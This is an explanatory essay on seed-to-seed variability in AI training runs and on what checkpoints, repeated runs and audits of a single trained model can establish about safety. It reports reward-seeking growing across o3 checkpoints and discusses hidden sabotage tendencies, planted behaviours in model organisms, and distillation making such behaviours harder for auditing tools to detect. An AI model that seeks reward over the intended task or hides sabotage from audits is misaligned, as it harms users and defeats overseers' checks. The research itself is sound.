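When researchers have repeated reinforcement learning, task scores have often been stable. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three seeds for each of two methods, all starting from the same 35-billion-weight model. Success rates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points, while the two methods differed by about 21 points on familiar kinds of task and 5 on unfamiliar ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of programming models, the standard deviation across three seeds was below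 0.5 points at 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion.

Other measures are less stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives on a measure of behavioural dependence, with three seeds for each. Rewarding accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, while rewarding faithfulness gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average is higher for faithfulness (0.084 against 0.029), but when each faithfulness run is paired with each accuracy run, accuracy is higher in two of the nine pairs and tied in one.

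A run can also fail temporarily. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one run's test score collapsed between steps 130 and 190. The experiments with another seed stopped at step 180, and stopping this run at a similar point would have ended it during its collapse.

For some of the most important questions, there is only one run to study. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines four checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. It finds that reward-seeking, a tendency to pursue whatever produces the reward instead of the intended task, is greater later in the run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looks for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and does not find it. The difference could come from the models' different training recipes,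 or from chance. With checkpoints from only one o3 run, we can't tell whether a second run would have changed in the same way.

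## Studying a frontier model that was trained only once

The o3 checkpoints in the last section come from a single reinforcement-learning run. A developer is unlikely to train a model of that size again just to see whether the result is the same, so researchers who want to explain such a model usually have only one run to study. Geologists and palaeontologists are used to this problem, because they study events that happened once and that no laboratory can repeat.

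### How geologists explain an event that happened once

The philosopher Carol Cleland disagrees with some experimental scientists who regard research of this kind as inferior because it can't test its hypotheses under controlled conditions. In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*, Cleland (2001) explains that an experimenter tests a general claim, such as that copper expands when heated, by creating the same condition repeatedly while varying everything else. A historical scientist wants to explain one particular event, and starts with puzzling *traces*, which are surviving effects of the event, and several rival hypotheses that could account for them.

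The scientist then looks for a "smoking gun". Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, defines this as a trace that singles out one of the available hypotheses as the best explanation of all the traces found so far. The conclusion is provisional, since someone may later propose a better hypothesis or find a trace that doesn't fit.

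Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Before 1980, the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite impact. Geologists then found large amounts of iridium in the rock layer that marks the end of the period. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but more concentrated in meteorites and deep inside the Earth, so it could have come from an impact or from eruptions. The same layer also contains a great deal of shocked quartz, whose crystals were damaged by extreme pressure, and no known volcanic process could have produced so much of it.

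That established that a large impact had happened, but the impact became the best explanation of the extinction only when it was clear that the dinosaurs had died out fairly quickly at around the same time.

Cleland thinks historical scientists can often expect to find such evidence because of an asymmetry that the philosopher David Lewis described. An event usually has many separate effects, and a few of them are enough to show that it happened. In this sense, the present *overdetermines* the past. A criminal who wants to leave no evidence, for example, has to remove every footprint and fingerprint separately. A geologist can infer an ancient eruption from a little ash or pumice, but predicting an eruption is hard because it depends on many conditions, some of them unknown.

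Derek Turner, whose reading of Gould appeared earlier, doubts that this makes historical science as secure as experiment. *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) argues that scientists may be unable to choose between hypotheses even when the present overdetermines the past. For example, the decisive traces might be out of reach, or nobody might know how to interpret them. In *Historical geology* (2013), Turner adds that some important historical research doesn't involve searching for a smoking gun.

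Adrian Currie, McConwell's co-author, argues that historical scientists rely on much more than traces. They also use what they know about how past events depended on one another, and they study substitutes for things they can't observe. For example, they can investigate how an extinct predator hunted by examining living animals with similar teeth or building a computer model of its jaw.

Cleland is more cautious about models, because a model can only show the consequences of the conditions its makers put into it. Early simulations of a "snowball Earth", completely covered in ice, suggested that nothing could have ended the freeze. The modellers had forgotten volcanoes, which would have kept releasing carbon dioxide until the greenhouse effect melted the ice.

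### Finished weights, checkpoints and logs as traces

The finished weights of a neural network contain information about its training, but how much depends on how it was trained. In the earlier two-weight network, plain gradient descent kept a² − b² at its starting value, so someone could calculate that value from the finished weights, but enough weight decay erased this information.

Saved checkpoints can reveal much more. Naomi Saphra, who worked with Juneja on the fine-tuned BERT models, explains in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) why that study needed them. The two clusters suggested that runs had become trapped in different loss basins, but the models in the worse cluster might only have been at an early stage of training that every model would eventually leave. In that case, the study would have found only that some runs learned more slowly than others.

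Either trapping or slowness could explain the finished models. The checkpoints were stronger evidence for trapping, because models near the centre of the worse cluster settled there more firmly as training continued. Slowness explained part of the pattern, since some other models left that cluster.

The ten restarts from one *K2-Horizon* checkpoint pose a similar puzzle in a much larger run. Of the six attempts that got far enough, five spiked at almost the same step. Spikes were so rare in this run that five would almost never fall in the same short stretch by chance. Something the attempts shared, such as the network's state at the checkpoint or the batches that came next, must have made a spike likely, though not certain, since the sixth attempt got through without one.

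The team could test whether the spike came mainly from the suspect batches or from the state of the network by resuming from the same checkpoint with those batches moved to a later point. The batches would be the main cause if the spike moved with them, and the state of the network would be the main cause if the spike still occurred at the same step.

Such restarts are partial replays, like Blount's experiments with frozen bacteria. They use much less compute than full repeats when they begin late. Ten restarts from 90 percent of the way through a run use about as much compute as one complete run, whereas Madaan and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model from start to finish ten times. If all ten restarts gave the same outcome, a researcher could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 26 percent of continuations from that checkpoint would end differently. The result would not apply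 to runs that had reached a different state by then.

The researcher's question also matters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of *data attribution*, which aims to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again. Others keep the actual order and estimate how much each example influenced this particular model. The answers can differ because examples that come later in training have more influence. An example that happened to come near the end might explain a lot about one model but very little about what the recipe usually produces.

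### Model families and small repeated runs

Developers often train a family of models that differ mainly in size, and researchers can compare them. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues analysed checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They found that models of different sizes made most of their progress on similar tokens when they were at the same perplexity. Loss on the other tokens stagnated, or rose for a time before falling again.

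Different models also seem to learn in much the same order. Trott's essay *How a model got its weights* describes a study that compared language models with simple tables of word counts. At around step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled the overall frequencies of single words. Later they most resembled counts of two-word sequences, then of three-, four- and five-word sequences. Other researchers have found this progression in models of various sizes trained on different data, so anyone studying a single large run could reasonably expect it there too.

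A pattern that appears at every size in a model family is unlikely to be an accident of one run. An oddity in only one model is harder to interpret if there is only one run of each size, because it could come from the model's size or from its seed. A model's own earlier checkpoints can also be a better guide than other models in its family. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that intermediate checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which texts a model will have memorized.

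Small repeated runs can replace an experiment that is too expensive at full scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used them to investigate why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2025. For each year, they took a public dataset and a published model design with its training settings. They then trained small models that combined data from one year with the design and settings from another, using several seeds to reduce noise. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, while better designs and settings made it 3.7 times more so.

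Patel and Han's largest runs used about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Each of Madaan's runs used nearly 900 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and the largest models use far more. An improvement that helps only in large runs would look worthless in Patel and Han's experiments. They also used public data and designs, which may differ from what the leading companies use.

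### Features left over from training

Saphra argues that researchers can misunderstand a finished model if they ignore its history. She calls the practice of examining only the final network "interpretability creationism". Some of the features found this way may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, having developed for a reason that no longer applies. Others may be side effects of training that never had a use.

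In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though the neurons look necessary for recognizing cats. She concludes that these neurons might be left over from early training and might even hold the network back.

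However, the experiment shows only that a network doesn't need these neurons if it never develops them. A network that has developed them may still rely on them.

Disabling the neurons in the finished network may not settle whether they are useful, even though the network's present weights determine everything it does. Saphra argues that the rest of the network may have adjusted to a useless feature, so that removing it does damage anyway. Disabling neurons also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which alone may make it behave erratically.

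Saphra and her colleagues tested a more complicated case, which she describes in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. BERT and similar models learn by filling in hidden words. Some of their attention heads link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads harmed the models more than removing others, which suggested that the models used them to handle grammar.

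However, across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the strength of this attention pattern did not correlate significantly with loss or with scores on a grammar test. This would make sense if the pattern were a leftover, although Saphra acknowledges that its strength may have varied too little between seeds to show an effect.

The training history suggested otherwise. When the researchers retrained BERT with three seeds, the pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and scores on the grammar test jumped immediately afterwards. When they altered training to encourage the pattern, both changes happened earlier. Suppressing it throughout training left the model poor at grammar to the end.

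The pattern therefore helps this kind of model learn grammar, which is evidence that it isn't just a side effect. It may still be vestigial by the end of training, because a model could need the pattern to learn grammar but not to use grammar afterwards. Suppressing the pattern only late in training, and giving the model time to adjust, would help show whether the model still needs it.

Saphra accepts that some claims about a finished model can be made without studying its training, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property, and that watching a model train is not enough to establish a cause. Trott likewise warns that an attention head and a skill can develop at the same time without the head being responsible for the skill. He and Rivière therefore disabled their two heads in the smallest Pythia model at every checkpoint. Disabling them did no harm before the model could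 tell word meanings apart but impaired the model afterwards, which is better evidence of the heads' role than the timing alone.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Researchers sometimes have a series of models, each from its own training run. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

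The published figure is log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after the first three words. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.51. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses over all tokens.

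OpenAI measured this on part of its own codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, the company considers this code a good test because it has never been public, so the models can't have memorized it.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. As Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In terms of perplexity, a decline of about 2 percent a year became one of about 14 percent. There are several possible explanations for the change:

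- AI systems may have started to speed up research on pretraining.
- Older research may have paid off all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated ideas and used computing power that had become available in the meantime.
- Newer models may have trained on more code, which would help them on this test more than on other text.
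- The way OpenAI measured the loss may have distorted the trend.
- The later runs may have been lucky.

Studies of repeated runs make luck an unlikely explanation. The largest standard deviation in loss between seeds that *SPICE* cites is 0.011, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.016 for the difference between two runs. Half a year of the new trend changes loss by 0.078, about five times that. A year of the old trend changes it by only 0.022, so chance could easily have decided which of two earlier models did better. The comparison is rough because the 0.011 comes from much smaller models and different test text.

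The main doubt about measurement concerns the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file add up to 150. The average is 0.50 if the old tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens and 0.56 if the new one splits it into 270, although the model predicts the file equally well in both cases.

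An uncorrected change of this kind would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the old trend look too flat and the acceleration too large. It could not explain why the loss fell faster after February 2026. The same post reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The post's author doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

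The remaining explanations are harder to choose among because the models differ in size as well as date. GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. If the newest models lay on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs would be enough to explain the acceleration, but if they lay well below it, the methods or the data must have improved.

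Measuring the loss on unpublished text other than code would show whether the training mixture was responsible. Learning whether people or AI systems found the improvements, and when, would require OpenAI's internal research records. gw treats the accumulated research as the default explanation but does not claim that it is definitely true.

Even a complete explanation of these losses would leave out much of what matters about the models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a similar loss curve for Anthropic's models and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. The measure therefore can't help explain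 the reward-seeking that Apollo Research and OpenAI found in o3.

### Good records, limited access

A developer can record a training run far more completely than rocks record an asteroid impact. The K2-Horizon team saved about 1,800 checkpoints during pretraining. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone would take up about 1.35 petabytes, which is feasible for an organization that can train such a model. With complete checkpoints and the original data, the team could rerun any stretch of training. Some things may still go unrecorded, such as rounding differences or the reasons for a decision that nobody wrote down.

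Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that provide some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training. Outside researchers get to examine more than one run of a large model even less often.

Outsiders who do get access may be unable to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators internal evidence but redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning.

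Access did not remove all the uncertainty either, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cleland describes a similar difficulty with the Viking landers, which tested Martian soil for life in 1976. When one lander added nutrients to a sample, the soil released gas, as it would if it contained microbes, and heating the soil beforehand prevented the reaction. But a second dose of nutrients unexpectedly produced no new burst of gas. The landers could not run the further experiments needed to explain this, and scientists were still arguing about the result decades later. The developer of an AI model can usually go back to a saved checkpoint and run the missing experiment, if it is willing to pay for it.

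## What an audit of one trained model can establish

An outside evaluator given access to a frontier model usually receives one set of weights. Whether that is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to show. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues distinguish claims about an *artifact*, meaning one trained model, from claims about the *procedure*, meaning the training recipe that created it. A claim about the procedure is about the models that the recipe tends to produce.

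Most of the thousands of papers describing BERT's abilities had relied on a few released copies. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new BERT models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new ones. But it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions, and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Either way, a finding that holds for the released copy may not hold for BERT models in general.

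### Which claims need other runs

An audit of whether a deployed model will help someone make a weapon should test the deployed weights. Everyone who uses the model uses a copy of those weights, so what another seed would have produced doesn't affect those users.

People often want more from an audit than this, however.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Models to test |
|---|---|---|
| This model refuses 95 percent of these requests | Artifact | This model |
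| The next model from this recipe will do the same | Procedure | Several runs of the recipe |
| This safety method works better than that one | Procedure | Several runs with each method |

A claim about one model can also depend on a claim about the training procedure. Suppose the tests cannot rule out a hidden behaviour, and the developer argues that the model is safe because its training method removes such behaviours. The strength of that argument depends on how often the method works, and one model provides only a single trial. In the refusal study, models from different pretraining runs refused noticeably different prompts after the same safety training.

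Trott compares generalizing from one language model to sampling in the study of the human mind, where researchers have relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. A researcher describing a single model can list the attention heads that do a certain job. To generalize, the researcher has to specify the population of models the claim covers, and it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds are arguably the simplest population to study.

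### Gender bias in 25 BERT models

Sellam and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary researcher who measures a gender bias of 0.35 in one BERT model. A treatment lowers it to 0.25. The researcher then pretrains a new model with the treatment applied from the start, and measures 0.30. The researcher can't tell whether the second approach is worse or the new model just had an unlucky seed.

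Their real experiment used coreference systems, programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. The test sentences mentioned 60 occupations, with male, female or neutral pronouns. The bias score was the correlation, across occupations, between a system's gender leaning and American statistics on the proportion of men and women. A score of 0 means the system's leanings are uncorrelated with the statistics.

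Sellam and colleagues trained five coreference systems on top of each of the 25 BERT models. Accuracy was about 63 percent for every pretraining seed, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. An auditor with only one of these models could have reported very little bias or a great deal, depending on which one it was.

To reduce the bias, they continued pretraining each model for 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Scores after the treatment still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so some treated models were more biased than some untreated ones. But each treated model could be compared with its own untreated version, and most were less biased than that version.

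To measure the uncertainty in such averages, they developed the *multi-bootstrap*. It works as follows:

1. Draw 25 models at random from the 25, putting each one back after drawing it. Some models will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way.
3. Calculate the result for the models and occupations drawn.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how much the result varies.

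For a paired comparison, each draw uses the same seeds for the treated and untreated models, so differences that existed before the treatment largely cancel out. The p-value is the share of draws in which the effect has the opposite sign, and it was 0.001 for the reduction in bias.

Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text. These models' average bias was lower still, at 0.19, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The p-value would have been 0.005 if they had redrawn only the models and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, and 0.053 if they had redrawn only the occupations, so ignoring either source of uncertainty would have made the result look stronger than it was. These p-values also suggest that the small number of occupations contributed more uncertainty than the number of seeds, so adding occupations would have helped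 more than training more models.

### When seed differences are noise

Biderman and colleagues point out that every scientific theory requires choosing what to explain and what to treat as a confounder, and that AI researchers often make this choice without noticing. Averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise. That is appropriate for testing whether swapping pronouns reduces bias, but it can't explain why one pretraining run ended with a bias of 0.1 and another with 0.7, because the average discards that difference.

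The choice also affects how much detail a claim should include. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a claim that neuron 347 in layer 8 detects a certain grammatical role. If different neurons do this in other runs, the neuron's number is an accident of one run and doesn't belong in a general theory. But neuron 347 may be exactly what someone monitoring a single deployed model should watch.

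They consider the most demanding sign of scientific understanding to be the ability to design a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. This requires knowing which behaviours are stable enough to aim for, and a developer who has always treated seed differences as noise may not know that.

### More test questions or more runs

Suppose an auditor tests one model on n questions and uses its score to estimate the average accuracy of all models from the same recipe. The uncertainty has two parts:

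total variance = run variance + (item variance / n).

Run variance is how much the models' true accuracies differ between seeds. Item variance is how much one model's results differ from question to question. A longer test reduces only the contribution of item variance to the uncertainty of the estimate. Testing k independent runs divides the contribution of run variance by k.

The table gives standard deviations, in percentage points, for an invented recipe. Its models average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. For a single question, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points. The entries in the last column are upper limits.

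| Questions | Estimate of this model's accuracy | Estimate of the recipe's average from one run | The same from ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

With 10,000 questions, the auditor knows this model's accuracy to within a fraction of a point but the recipe's average only to within a few points. Asking a hundred times as many questions would hardly improve the estimate of that average. A margin of error calculated from the test questions alone covers only the uncertainty in the second column.

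The auditor also can't estimate the variance between runs from a single run. The figure of 2 points would have to come from other runs, perhaps of a smaller model, and might be wrong for the audited model.

### How much a clean record proves

Many safety questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work. If a share b of all runs have the tendency, the chance that k independent runs are all free of it is (1 − b)ᵏ. The largest b that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time is

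b = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the share of bad runs after k clean ones.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One clean run by itself provides almost no evidence about the training recipe. Someone who already has good reason to think bad runs are rare can be more confident than the table alone would justify, but that extra confidence comes from the earlier evidence.

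The runs must be independent at every stage of training that the claim covers. If a developer post-trains one base model ten times and all ten results are clean, the limit is 26 percent for post-training that base model. The developer still has only one independent run of the whole recipe, including pretraining.

The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a bad model. If the audit catches only a fraction d of bad models, the upper limit must be divided by d. With an audit that catches half of them, ten clean runs give a limit of 52 percent instead of 26, and three clean runs give no limit below 100 percent.

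### Choosing among several runs

If a developer trains ten models and releases the one with the best score, that score will tend to be too high. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, even if all ten models are equally good.

For the smaller of Jordan's two BERT models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, the best of ten would score about 1.2 points above average. Since the real differences had a standard deviation of only 0.21, the expected advantage on new questions is

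1.54 × 0.21² / 0.80 ≈ 0.08 points.

For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the best of ten would score about 3.4 points above average and keep about 3.0 of those points. In either case, retesting the chosen model on questions that weren't used to choose it would remove the inflation.

This gives a fair score for the chosen model, but it doesn't show what the recipe produces. The developer trained ten models and kept the best, so measuring how well that procedure works would mean repeating all of it. If the recipe is underspecified, the score also reveals little about behaviour the test doesn't cover.

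Discarded runs can matter even to someone who cares only about the released model. Suppose a developer keeps training new models until one passes a safety audit that catches 80 percent of bad models and never fails a good one. The chance that a model which passed is nevertheless bad is

b(1 − d) / (1 − bd).

If an audit passes bad models one fifth as often as good ones, and 10 percent of training runs produce bad models, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being bad. If 90 percent of runs produce bad models, the chance is 64 percent, even though the audit and its result are the same. A developer who discarded nine failed models before one passed has strong evidence of the higher rate, but an auditor who sees only the tenth model cannot know this. When an audit is imperfect, the record of failed runs is therefore also evidence about the deployed weights.

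### Test models with planted behaviours

To find out how often an audit catches bad models, researchers need models they know are bad. They make these, called *model organisms*, by deliberately training a behaviour into a model. If an auditing tool finds the planted behaviour, researchers take this as a sign that it might find one that arose in ordinary training.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method used to plant a behaviour in a model affects how easy the behaviour is to find. They trained 61 models with about a billion weights each. The planted behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion.

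They used seven training methods. Six added the behaviour to a finished model by training it on sample conversations, on documents containing the behaviour, or on pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh added the behaviour to the original post-training data of the open model OLMo 2. This last method is expensive, but closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

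A behaviour that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until each behaviour appeared about equally often in the models that had it. They also checked that the models rarely showed these behaviours in unrelated conversations.

They then tried four tools for examining a model's internal activity. One was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. How easy a behaviour was to find depended heavily on how it had been planted, and the planting methods that made it easiest to find varied with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Models from the seventh method were usually among the hardest to interpret.

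Some of the models that were hardest to audit came from *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's answers. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 distilled models by training clean models on answers from models that had the behaviour. On average, investigators using the activation oracle identified the behaviour 41 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16 percent of the time in the distilled ones. When the teacher had learned the behaviour from pairs of answers, they identified it in the distilled models less than 6 percent of the time.

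If an audit had these average detection rates, ten clean runs at the 41 percent rate would put an upper limit of 63 percent on the share of bad runs. At the 5.6 percent rate, the limit would be 88 percent even after 59 clean runs. An auditor who had tested the tool on only one kind of model organism could badly misjudge what a clean result means.

The "lottery" in the title refers mostly to the training recipe rather than the seed. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with two other data orders, the scores hardly changed. But these models were hard to interpret under most methods, which left little room for the scores to vary. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other behaviours. All the models were also small, and a harmless fixation on submarines may be easier or harder to find than a tendency to deceive.

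The tools generally worked best when they compared a model with a version that lacked the behaviour. A frontier model may have no such natural counterpart. Access to earlier checkpoints could therefore help an auditor even when the claim is only about the deployed weights.

### When a retrained model needs a new evaluation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its rules for the most advanced models, which appear on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, require a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the market. The developer has to update its report on the model if there are reasonable grounds to think the case for its safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the developer makes such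 a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

A model that a developer pretrained again from scratch would presumably count as a new model and need its own assessment. But the code relaxes some requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, including the need for independent external evaluators. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

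- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities are no higher, apart from negligible differences.
- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

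A second run of the same recipe could easily seem to meet all three conditions. Its benchmark scores would probably be close to the first run's, and nobody would know of any difference in its tendencies unless they had looked for one. The code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, and a regulator could argue that studies of repeated runs give reasonable grounds to check. But the conditions don't mention seeds or repeated training, so the developer would have to make that connection.

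OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code closely. It lists further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities as a reason to update the model's safety report, and it says that lighter tests may be appropriate when an updated model is released. It has no rule about seeds or repeated runs. It treats the result of a single attempt to measure a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better prompting or tools might reveal more. This accounts for uncertainty about what one model can do, but not for differences between models.

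Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. Between reports, the company publishes an extra analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, or if an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A retrained model with the same capabilities would appear in the next regular report, but retraining would not by itself require an extra analysis.

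GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with frameworks similar to these two policies. The code and both policies rely heavily on material changes in capability, the property that varies least between seeds. A rule that allowed for differences like those in the refusal study would require new tests of a model's responses to harmful requests after every pretraining run, even if the recipe and benchmark scores were unchanged. These tests would cost very little compared with the pretraining.

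### Affordable ways to repeat training

Developers can repeat only part of the training process, and the cheapest part to repeat is usually post-training. This shows how reliable a safety method is on one base model, which may be all a developer needs to know if every planned product uses that model.

Repeating only the post-training is a poor substitute for repeating the pretraining if the claim is about the whole recipe. In the refusal study, the pretraining run accounted for 32 percent of the variance in average refusal rates and the post-training seed for 19 percent. Using these percentages as variances, an estimate from one base model post-trained ten times has a variance of 32 + 19/10 = 33.9. An estimate from two base models post-trained once each has a variance of 32/2 + 19/2 = 25.5. The second design is more precise with a fifth as many post-training runs, although it needs another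 pretraining run. The percentages are rough and may differ for other behaviours.

Where several base models already exist, researchers can apply a treatment to each and compare it with the original, as Sellam and colleagues did. They trained 25 BERT models for 50,000 extra steps each, or 1.25 million steps in total, which is less than the 2 million steps used to pretrain one model. Pretraining 25 models from scratch on the swapped text took 40 times as many steps as the extra training.

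Developers can also run a smaller version of the recipe many times. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth as many tokens, needs about a hundredth of the computation. Fifty-nine such runs would use about 60 percent as much computation as the full run. If all were clean, the upper limit on the share of bad runs would be 5 percent, but only for the small recipe. Repeating the runs at two or three sizes would show whether the share changes with scale, though a behaviour that needs a large model's abilities might not appear in any of them.

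Restarting the large run from saved checkpoints avoids the problem of scale. Each row below costs about as much as one full run.

| Restart point | Number of restarts | Upper limit on the share of bad continuations if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 2 | 78% |
| 90 percent of the way | 10 | 26% |
| 95 percent | 20 | 14% |
| 99 percent | 100 | 3% |

Later restarts give a tighter limit, but on a smaller part of the training. A hundred clean restarts from the 99 percent point show only that the last 1 percent of training rarely turns this run bad. A developer could begin with a few late restarts, because they take little compute and a single bad result would show that the outcome was still undecided that late in training. If they all give the same result, the developer could move on to earlier checkpoints.
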